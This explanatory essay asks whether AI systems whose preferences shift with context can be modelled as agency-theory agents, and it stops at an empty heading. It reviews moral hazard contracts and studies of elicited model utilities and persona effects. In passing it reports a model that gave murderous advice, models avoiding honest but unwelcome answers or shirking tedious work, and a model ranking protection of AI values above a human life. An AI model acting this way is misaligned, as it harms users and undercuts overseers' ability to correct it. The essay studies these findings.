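# Can an AI system whose preferences change with context be modelled as an agent with a fixed utility function?

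## What does agency theory assume about an agent's preferences?

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal wants a task done, and an agent with interests of its own does it. The principal and agent might be a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, or a patient and a doctor. Because the principal cannot watch everything the agent does, it offers a contract, which is a rule fixed in advance that ties consequences for the agent to results both sides can observe. Economists then ask which contract leaves the principal best off.

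People and firms now also delegate work to AI systems built on language models, which are programs that produce text, code and actions in reply to written instructions. Applying agency theory to such a system requires a description of its preferences, which economists give as a utility function. This function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the outcome with the highest number, or the highest expected number where chance plays a part. The standard theory assumes that each agent has one fixed utility function. Language models, however, may rank the same outcomes differently when the text around the question changes, so one function may not be enough to describe them.

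### The hidden-action model

In the standard model of delegation, the principal offers a contract, which the agent accepts or declines. An agent that accepts chooses an action that the principal cannot see. The action and chance together produce a result, both sides observe it, and payment follows. Careful work takes effort from the agent, but the principal collects most of the benefit, and the result is only imperfect evidence of what the agent did. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

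In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström gave the model its classic form, building on work by James Mirrlees. His agent has the utility U(w) − V(a), where w is the payment and V(a) is the burden of taking action a. The principal chooses a payment rule and a target action under two constraints. The agent must expect at least as much utility as it could get elsewhere, or it will decline, and the target action must be the one that gives the agent the most expected utility under that payment rule. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run, but his payment can depend only on how long it actually ran.

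Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, gave a reliable way to solve such problems. For each action, the principal finds the best way to induce it by solving a convex program, a comparatively easy kind of optimisation problem. The principal then chooses the most profitable action.

In Holmström's version, payment by results is expensive because the agent dislikes risk. Carroll's (2021) textbook chapter, *Contract Theory*, also covers a version in which the agent is risk-neutral and the obstacle is instead that payments cannot fall below zero. This second version needs only arithmetic, and it suits an AI agent, which has no wealth of its own to forfeit.

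### A worked example

Suppose success at a task is worth 10 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. The agent can work carefully or quickly. Careful work succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs the agent 1. Quick work succeeds with probability 0.5 and costs nothing. The principal sees only whether the task succeeded, and it cannot make the agent pay for failure.

If the bonus for success is b, careful work gives the agent 0.9b − 1 on average and quick work gives it 0.5b. The agent works carefully if 0.9b − 1 is at least 0.5b, so b must be at least 1/0.4 = 2.5.

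| | Careful work | Quick work |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost to the agent | 1 | 0 |
| Agent's utility, bonus of 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Principal's earnings, bonus of 2.5 | 6.75 | 3.75 |
| Principal's earnings, no bonus | 9 | 5 |

Without a bonus, the agent works quickly and the principal earns 5. With a bonus of 2.5, the agent works carefully and the principal earns more, 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75. A larger bonus would cost the principal more without making the agent work any better. Paying for failure would be worse still, because the principal would have to raise the bonus for success by the same amount to keep the agent careful.

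The principal pays only for success because success is evidence of careful work. Success is 1.8 times as likely under careful work as under quick work, while failure is a fifth as likely. These ratios, called likelihood ratios, also determine the shape of the best contract in the general model, as Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*.

With a bonus of 2.5, the agent keeps 1.25 after its costs. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. It exists because the principal can't see the agent's action and can't impose penalties. A principal that could see the action would pay 1 for careful work and earn 8. A principal that could impose penalties would also earn 8, by paying the agent 2 for success and charging it 8 for failure. The agent would then average zero from careful work and lose 3 on average from quick work.

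### Where the calculation relies on the agent's preferences

Three assumptions carry this result: the agent's preferences are stable, the principal knows them, and the agent best-responds to the contract.

Stability matters because the principal sets the bonus before the agent acts. The principal calculates the bonus using a cost of 1 for careful work, and the agent must still have that cost when it chooses. Suppose the cost has risen to 1.2. Careful work now gives the agent 2.25 − 1.2 = 1.05, while quick work still gives it 1.25, so it works quickly. The principal pays the bonus whenever quick work succeeds and earns 3.75, less than the 5 it would have earned with no bonus. This small change in cost alters the agent's choice because the principal offers the smallest bonus that is enough for careful work. With a bonus of 2.5 and a cost of 1, the agent is indifferent between the two actions,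 and the usual convention, which Carroll makes explicit, is that it then takes the action the contract recommends.

Fixed preferences would still be of little use to a principal that did not know them. In the example above, the 1 in 1/0.4 is the agent's cost of careful work, which the principal must know before it can write the contract. If that cost is really only 0.5, a bonus of 1.25 would have been enough, and the principal would have earned 7.875. In his lecture, Holmström explicitly assumes that the parties know each other's utility functions and agree on how actions lead to results, so the principal can predict the agent's behaviour without seeing it. He notes that, oddly, the best contract looks as if the principal were inferring from the result whether the agent worked hard, even though in the model the principal already knows that it did. In the example, the principal learns nothing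 new about the agent from a failure, but it would if the agent's preferences were in doubt.

Economists have loosened this assumption in several ways. In models of hidden information, the agent privately knows something that affects its preferences. Carroll analyses a principal that knows only some of the agent's possible actions, and shows that if any contract guarantees the principal a given positive payoff, so does one that pays the agent a fixed share of output. Both extensions keep the agent's objective fixed. Carroll's agent may take an action the principal did not foresee, but it still chooses whatever maximises its expected payment minus the cost of the action.

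Comparing 0.9b − 1 with 0.5b predicts behaviour only if the agent best-responds, meaning that it acts on that comparison. The bonus wastes 2.25 on average if the agent works carefully under any contract, and 1.25 if it works quickly under any contract. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes contracts for long-lived AI assistants, treats the agent's responsiveness as a quantity to measure, because "a contract is only an incentive if the agent's policy can act on it". A policy is the rule by which the agent selects its actions. Whether language models respond to incentives in this way is an empirical question.

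The cost of careful work also needs some interpretation when the agent is a machine. Most people dislike work, but designers could in principle give an AI system a reward function that removes any wish to shirk (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). In some settings, careful work still costs the agent money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that secretly chooses between a cheap and an expensive language model and decides how many tokens (the small units of text that such models process) to spend on the task. The principal sees only the quality of the output and gives the agent a share of its value, while the agent pays for the tokens. Token prices can be looked up, and they don't change when the task is reworded. Where the agent pays no such bill, the cost of careful work has to represent whatever in the system's objective favours the quick route over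 the careful one. That is much harder to determine, and it may depend on what the system has been told.

### Prompts, system prompts and instances

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model does nothing until it receives text. A prompt is text that someone gives it, such as a question or a task. A system prompt is text that the company deploying the model places before the user's words, often to assign a role, set limits or state a goal. Users generally cannot see it. The model's context is everything in its input when it acts, including these texts, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. An instance is one running copy of the model working on one context. The same weights can run many instances at once. One may be checking invoices for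 a bank under strict instructions while another haggles over a second-hand car for a private buyer, and neither has the other's text in its input. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds that such agents typically exist for a single task and then disappear, so the threat of later punishment, which helps to discipline human employees, cannot discipline them.

Such a system's choices therefore depend on both its weights and its context. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, separate a model's "inherent" preferences from those that a prompt induces, for instance by telling the model that it is a baby who loves candy. The inherent preferences can affect how far the model goes along with the prompt. In their framework, the system is a consultant that has little information beyond its exchange with the user, and its preferences can depend only on that transcript, not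 on what happens afterwards. In the worked example, a bonus can therefore influence such an agent only if it is mentioned in the context.

### How economists judge the fit

Immorlica and colleagues nonetheless recommend modelling these systems as economic agents. They argue that training gives a system objectives, and that the system then acts as if it were maximising implicit preferences, which may differ from the user's. Hadfield and Koh partly agree. Developers build AI agents to achieve objectives with the actions and information available, and economists describe decision makers in the same way. Some experiments have also found that language models make choices consistent with maximising expected utility. But Hadfield and Koh decline to take existing models of human agents and relabel the humans as AI.

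One of Hadfield and Koh's reasons is that too little is known even about current systems, and they cite recent work that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences at all. Findings about today's models may also fail to hold for the next generation, and small differences between people and machines can grow once many agents interact. Their remaining reason concerns what an AI agent is optimising. A developer specifies a reward and training produces behaviour that scores well on it, but the specification is always incomplete, much as a contract between two firms cannot cover every event. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that researchers trained to write insecure code, which then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

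Better experiments could settle whether a system's preferences are stable, though such evidence dates quickly. The September 2025 draft of Hadfield and Koh's chapter also cited poor scores by 2024 models on tests of economic reasoning, but they had cut the passage by December. It is harder to settle what a system is optimising. Its preferences might be stable without anyone having identified them, and the principal would then have no way to compute the 2.5.

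*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic preferences change with the way the options are presented. Classical mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules for agents with private information, gives each agent a fixed type drawn from a known distribution. The principal may not know the agent's preferences, but the theory assumes they don't change. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that this approach fails for language models, partly because one model produces different rankings under different prompts. It replaces the fixed type with a function that assigns each permitted prompt a probability distribution over the ways the agent might value the outcomes. It also relaxes the assumption that the agent chooses its best response, since the agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead and may make errors within that range.

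The problem of hidden action remains. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), a position paper about AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents, argues that even if a principal could see a model's internal states, this would not ensure a reliable reading of its intent. If that is right, there is still a good reason to use agency theory, even where its assumption of a fixed utility function is in doubt.

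An older dispute concerns how much of agency theory carries over to AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson addressed the fear that increasingly capable AI agents would collect ever larger agency rents and leave people worse off than before. He put the burden of argument on those who say that AI is radically different from the cases in the large existing literature. Two critics replied in 2020 that agency models are brittle, because each describes a specific relationship in a highly structured setting and its conclusions can be very sensitive to its assumptions. After an extensive search, they had found two models in which the agent reasons better than the principal. They added that most models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, an assumption that people worried about AI accidents doubt.

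Hanson answered that thousands of critiques take this form, and that one could make the same complaint against any area of theory in any field. The critics said they had never called the theory useless. They thought existing agency models could not show how large the rents would be, but that new ones built with AI in mind could.

Hanson has a point, since a list of unrealistic assumptions proves very little. An unrealistic assumption matters if an error of plausible size changes the agent's action, and that varies from case to case. In the worked example, if the true cost of careful work is 0.9 instead of 1, the agent still works carefully and the principal just pays somewhat too much. If it is 1.1, the agent switches to quick work and the principal's earnings fall from 6.75 to 3.75. Hanson and his critics argued about rents and unforeseen actions and did not address whether preferences are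 stable. For a language model, the size of the error depends on how much its preferences change between contexts, which experiments can measure.

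## Do language models keep the same preferences in every context?

In most of these experiments, researchers ask a language model to choose between two outcomes, repeat the question for many pairs, and then look for a utility function that reproduces the choices. They call the method pairwise elicitation and the resulting function an elicited utility. The best evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from this method, as does much of the evidence that those preferences shift with context.

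### From answers to a utility function

Most later studies follow the procedure that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues set out in *Utility Engineering* (2025). The researchers describe two outcomes to a model, label them A and B, ask which it would prefer, and accept only a one-letter answer. For example, the model might choose between receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. Answers can vary between attempts, so the researchers ask each question ten times and record how often the model picks each outcome. They also swap the order of the options, because some models favour one letter.

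To turn these percentages into utilities, they fit a Thurstonian model, a standard statistical description of noisy choices. It gives each outcome a utility that varies at random around a mean μ, with variance σ². The language model picks outcome x over outcome y whenever the utility of x happens to be higher, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ approaches 1 as the gap between the means grows.

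Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 0, the fall in poverty has a mean utility of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The gap in means is 1 and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so the language model should choose the fall in poverty with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. With a gap of 2 the probability would be about 98%, and with no gap it would be 50%.

One pair of outcomes can't show whether a utility function fits, because some gap in means will match any percentage. Testing the fit requires a third outcome on the same scale. If a cure for Alzheimer's disease has a mean of 2 and the same variance, the formula predicts that the language model will choose the cure over the kayak 98% of the time. If it usually chooses the kayak instead, its preferences are circular and no utility function can fit them. Researchers therefore hold back some pairs, fit the utilities to the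 rest, and count how many of the held-back choices the utilities predict.

The formula uses only differences between means, so adding 10 to every mean does not change its result. Because the zero point is a convention, ratios of utilities are harder to interpret than rankings.

### Evidence for one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 500 outcomes and 23 models, from very small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the probability of finding a cycle was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices held out of the fitting more accurately in larger models. When the outcomes included gambles, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results in larger models. This matters for contracts because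 a bonus for success is such a gamble, and the standard model of delegation assumes that the agent values it this way.

They then checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered capitalisation and punctuation, added typing errors, reworded the questions and replaced the labels A and B with others. They also placed long, unrelated records of software work before the questions. In each case the new utilities correlated strongly with the old ones.

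Newer models pass the same basic test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with a stricter method, in which the model has to carry out the task it chooses. They too found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones.

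These results show that a model's choices fit one ranking when researchers ask about every pair in the same way, but not that the ranking stays the same when circumstances change. The software records came closest to testing this, but they were irrelevant to the question the model was asked. When Mazeika and colleagues changed something relevant, the utilities shifted a great deal. To map political views, they told a model that it was a particular politician before asking the same kind of question. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The model was following an instruction to imitate someone, so this was not a failure of coherence. But companies also assign roles to the models they deploy, and a principal has to deal with the resulting preferences.

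### The same question inside a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the context without telling the model to adopt a persona. They placed each choice inside a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They named the task in a line before the question and, in another line after the options, told the model to reason within that task before choosing. A fifth, neutral condition contained only the question. They compared the preferences that the five contexts produced over 1.2 million choices by five models.

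In one of their two experiments, the models chose between 50 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, covering human lives, money, animals, world events and the situation of AI systems. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts. The Spearman correlation between the rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means the rankings are identical. But on average, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts.

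These two figures are compatible because small shifts in rank barely lower the correlation over a long list. If almost all of the 50 outcomes moved by four places, the correlation would still be about 0.96. No context makes a model prefer nuclear war to a small debt, and such extreme cases keep the overall ranking similar across contexts. Outcomes ranked close together can change places more easily. World events shifted least, by 1.4 places on average, compared with 2.9 for outcomes about human life and 3.1 for those about animals.

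| Model | Outcomes that change rank between some pair of contexts | Average shift in rank, in places | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3-30B-MoE | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68 times |

Trhlik and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive to context and the small Llama model the least. The counts of significant changes in the first column support this ranking, but the second column shows that the two models' outcomes moved by almost the same distance. If a small model answers more erratically, its outcomes must shift further for the change to be statistically significant. The count therefore depends on how consistently a model answers as well as on how much context affects it.

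The exchange rates, meaning how much of one thing a model would give up for another, changed more between contexts than the rankings did. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in all five contexts and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. When they valued human lives against a large sum of money, the largest was about 1.9 times the smallest.

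Some of this variation comes from the method. Five noisy estimates of a single fixed ratio would also differ, and comparing the largest with the smallest exaggerates the difference. The typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. The researchers also had to choose a zero point, and they used "no change". An outcome that a model values about as much as no change has a utility close to zero, and dividing by that utility can make the ratio swing widely. This may be why the top 5% of pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more on average. Mazeika and colleagues instead computed exchange rates by fitting a curve for how utility grows with quantity and finding the amounts of two goods that have equal utility, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

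Still, arithmetic does not easily explain some of the reversals. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions listed. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

A writing task might have no more effect than any other change to the prompt. Trhlik and colleagues tested this in their other experiment, in which models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context significantly altered the pattern of choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%). Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, did so in 8 of 150 (5%). They ran these controls on only one model and only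 on questions about countries. For utilities, the best evidence that wording matters little is still Mazeika and colleagues' own checks.

The neutral question produced rankings further from the rest than any other context except the Reddit post. All five models favoured richer Western countries more under the neutral question than they did on average. Earlier studies asked only the neutral question, so their results describe models in a situation that seldom arises in use.

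Even a small difference in role can change a language model's preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models to compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. The models judged the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, roles that should not call for different opinions about a letter. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

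For a contract, the exchange rates matter more than the ranking. In the worked example, the smallest bonus that secures careful work is the cost of that work divided by 0.4. If a change of context multiplied that cost, measured in payment, by 2.47, the bonus would have to rise from 2.5 to about 6.2. The principal would then earn about 3.4, less than the 5 it would get by offering no bonus and accepting quick work. The factor of 2.47 is only a rough guide, because it comes from trade-offs between things like lives and money, and the effort of doing a task well was not among the outcomes compared. But it is far larger than the rise in cost from 1 to 1.1 that was enough to make the agent switch to quick work.

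### Making one outcome better

A utility function that fits a model's preferences over a fixed list of outcomes may fail when one of those outcomes is changed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this using the hard-to-dispute principle that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying only one property. Each set forms a ladder of seven tiers with the original in the middle. Human reviewers flagged ladders that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether the tiers ran from worse to better. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

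The researchers compared every tier with the same 30 other outcomes, asking 20 questions per pairing. For one ladder and one comparison outcome, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall from one tier to the next. A curve of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes. If the fifth win rate is 0.48 instead of 0.65, the curve fails, because the model chose the fifth tier less often than the fourth, even though the fifth is better. The monotonicity score is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that pass.

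The researchers ran most models twice, with and without reasoning, meaning that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
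| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average score across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Reasoning raised the scores of every version of GPT-5.4 considerably and those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron a little, but it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score by nearly nine points. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than model size. This holds within the GPT-5.4 family, but the other models are too few and too mixed to support it generally.

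When the researchers asked the models to compare two tiers of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures were not simply due to misreading the ladders. The failures appeared when the models compared each tier with an unrelated outcome.

The monotonicity score is strict about dips but lenient about flat curves. A single small dip fails an entire curve, even if the other six figures rise. The curves mostly did rise, and the closest curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in the win rates. A flat curve passes because it never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning only 58.0% of them showed a statistically reliable upward trend. The figure for GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning was 86.1%, although its monotonicity score was far lower. A flat curve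 may be sensible, for instance if a model would rather prevent a war than see any improvement in one person's finances, but it doesn't test whether the model tells better from worse.

The test is also stricter than the one Mazeika and colleagues used, and both sets of results can be right. A Thurstonian model treats a small dip as noise. In Ajayi and colleagues' data, a tier's position on its ladder helped predict held-back choices for about 95% of the ladders. One utility function can therefore predict most of a model's choices and still get the order of close neighbours wrong. A contract that relies on a small improvement to tip a decision, as the minimum bonus does, depends on those close comparisons.

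In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language model estimates how much a person would pay for something. If the model estimates 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, it should also estimate that a payment of 10 dollars would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The researchers found that a single utility function could not faithfully summarise the models' answers. However, the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the inconsistency may come from poor estimates rather than from instability in the models' own preferences.

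### Forced choices and neutral options

Pairwise elicitation makes a model choose even when it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models then often pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, with GPT-4o tending to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. They interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns these choices into a 50% preference, and the utilities then predict held-out choices much better. Wang and colleagues also found that several of their models strongly favoured one position, and they estimated this tendency separately so that it would not distort the measured preferences.

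Khan and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a "no preference" option. They retested a well-known finding from *Utility Engineering*, that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked it to rate its preference between the lives of people from each pair of the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

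Khan and colleagues concluded that such preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked outright, even though its pattern of choices showed that it did. Offering a neutral option is similar to asking outright. GPT-4o may choose that option because it is indifferent, or because it was trained to describe all lives as equal, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also measured something different, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates.

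For a principal who delegates a task, the disagreement matters less than it seems. An agent that must divide a limited budget between countries faces a forced choice, so the forced-choice results better predict what it will do. An agent that can decline or refer the decision back may behave as it did when offered the neutral option. The available actions are part of the contract's setting, so the principal has some control over which behaviour it gets.

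Khan and colleagues also found that the format of ordinary survey questions has large effects. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of a worded answer, often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between two countries. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that relabelling the options in a pairwise question makes little difference, because placing an opinion on a graded scale is a different task from choosing between two outcomes. Researchers adopted pairwise questions partly because questionnaire answers had proved so unstable.

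### What models say and what they do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show when the choices have consequences. The two often differ in people. A principal mainly needs to know a language model's revealed preferences, but most of the evidence so far is about stated ones.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared language models' general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and followed each with specific cases. In one case, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person. In a variation, it would hit two instead of five. They estimated how likely each model was to follow a principle when asked the general question and when given the specific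 cases. The two probabilities differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Part of that gap does not show inconsistent preferences. Someone may consistently sacrifice one person to save five but refuse to sacrifice two to save the same five. The extra victim changes the possible outcomes, so the different choice does not show context-dependent preferences in the sense relevant here. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays a man named Peter who picks between two women, and a belief about what most people do does not commit him to either choice. Some other pairs match more closely, such as the question of whether models should avoid gender stereotypes, followed by a sentence about a nurse or an engineer in which the model has to choose between "she" and "he".

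Wang and colleagues object that even the concrete scenarios were hypothetical, so the model faced no consequences. In their own experiments, models had to do what they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks were matched for length, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. In a third, they chose between professional tasks from different industries and preferred scientific and technical work to real estate.

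The aversion to tedious work is the closest match in these studies to the cost of careful work in the worked example. It appeared even though the model was not charged for the tokens it used, which suggests that a cost of this kind can exist without such a charge. However, the experiment did not quantify the aversion. Wang and colleagues also did not vary the surrounding context, so the preferences they found, like those in *Utility Engineering*, are stable under one way of asking. They mention a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues that directly compared stated with revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

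Mazeika and colleagues took a smaller step from stated preferences towards behaviour. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and checked whether the models chose the option with the highest elicited utility. The largest models did so in just over 60% of cases. This is a clear connection, but the utilities failed to predict many choices. Whether a model will also work harder to obtain an outcome with a high elicited utility is a separate question, and a contract depends on the answer.

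### Does coherence grow with capability?

Studies disagree about whether larger, more capable models have more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with a model's size and capability, and Wang and colleagues confirmed the trend with real tasks and newer models. But in Ajayi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models in the test, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

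This is partly because they measured different things. Larger models answer more decisively, and a decisive model seldom has circular preferences when the outcomes are far apart. Putting seven versions of one outcome in the right order requires finer distinctions, which a model can get wrong while answering each question with complete confidence. Ajayi and colleagues found win rates that were often close to 0 or 1 but did not rise in order.

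The evidence on the other side also has limits. The clearest comparison of sizes in the ladder test involves only three models, all from one family. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect this may make the small model's values more consistent. If so, comparing models within a family is a poor way to measure the effect of scale. Mazeika and colleagues found their trend across 23 models of very different ability, but nobody has yet reported the ladder test on the same range. So there is good evidence that more capable models have fewer circular preferences, but only weak evidence that they respond more coherently to small improvements in an outcome.

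Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that more capable models may not have more stable preferences across contexts either. Their most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the largest median shift in exchange rates, a factor of 3.68, and the small Llama model had the smallest. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and the most capable systems in any of these experiments predate the summer of 2026. But the findings don't rule out that a more capable model could behave more like an agent with a utility function within each context and still have a different utility function in the next one.

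## Why do a model's preferences change with its context?

A language model's weights are fixed, so if it chooses differently in a news article and in a school essay, the difference must come from the text it received or from chance. A model first learns to write in almost anyone's voice, and later training makes a helpful assistant's voice its default. The leading explanation is that the context gives the model clues about whose voice to use.

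### From predicting text to playing a character

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues, using a huge collection of books, articles, code and web forums. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what he would do to get it. A forum thread requires the same for every participant. Pretraining therefore leaves a model able to simulate many characters, or personas, whose values conflict.

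Such a model can already serve as a rough assistant. If someone gives it a transcript in which an assistant answers questions helpfully, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights to make the assistant's side of such dialogues more helpful, accurate and harmless. Marks and colleagues argue that this mainly refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the system behaves. The model can still produce the other characters.

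The third step happens each time someone uses the model. The text in its context is evidence about who is speaking and to whom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training has made a careful assistant 99 times as likely as a character who cuts corners. The careful assistant picks the careful option 90% of the time and the corner-cutter picks it 20% of the time, so the model picks it about 89% of the time overall. Now the model receives a context that is 50 times as likely to appear with the corner-cutter as with the careful assistant. The odds in favour of the careful assistant fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 50, and the model picks the careful option only about 67% of the time, even though the characters' preferences and the model's weights haven't changed. Nobody has shown that models literally do this calculation, but it illustrates how a few words can greatly change what a model chooses.

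The idea is older than its current name. In *Role play with large language models*, a 2023 article in Nature, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that role play is a useful way to understand how these systems behave. Marks and colleagues list the article among several forerunners and don't claim the idea as their own. Their contribution is to set out the account in detail and collect the evidence for it.

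Some of the evidence for the persona account comes from models that were trained to write insecure code and then gave murderous advice. On this account, training on such code raises the probability that the Assistant is the kind of character who would write it unasked, and that character may be malicious in other ways. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it no longer implies malice, so the model should not become broadly harmful. Researchers tested this prediction and found that the model did not become broadly harmful, even though the training outputs were almost the same.

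Even slight cues in the context may shift a model's preferences. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) describes an experiment in which models saw only a list of nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies, with yes or no answers that a model had given earlier under a harmful or a harmless persona. The answers usually shifted the models towards the persona that had produced them. This evidence is weak because Radmard had picked the questions that best separated the two personas, and LessWrong, the forum where the summary appeared, rejected it on quality grounds.

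The account also suggests why a writing task can change a model's choices when nobody has assigned it a role. Reddit posts and school essays have different authors, with different values, and a model learned from both. Trhlik and colleagues infer that the effect comes from pretraining rather than post-training, because all five of their models leaned further towards countries of the Global South in the video blog script than on average, whichever country the developer came from. This inference is loose, since developers had also post-trained all five models as assistants, leaving no pretrained-only model for comparison. The study also found that a question with no task around it produced formal, heavily hedged reasoning, much like an essay, so the absence of a task acts as a clue to what kind of author is writing.

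A model told to play a particular character can still behave differently from one setting to another. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave language models the same personality descriptions, such as "highly extroverted", in small talk, a refund dispute, a joint ranking of artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. A second model then rated each speaker's personality. The ratings separated high from low versions of a trait more clearly in the small talk and the ranking task than in the other two settings. Word counts changed little between settings, and agreeable speakers used about twice as many positive words as disagreeable ones in all four.

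Han and colleagues interpret the variation through Whole Trait Theory, from personality psychology, which treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extrovert can be quiet at a funeral and still be an extrovert. This is a reasonable description of people, who carry goals and relationships from one setting to the next. The experiment does not show whether a language model carries anything comparable between contexts.

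### What the persona account leaves open

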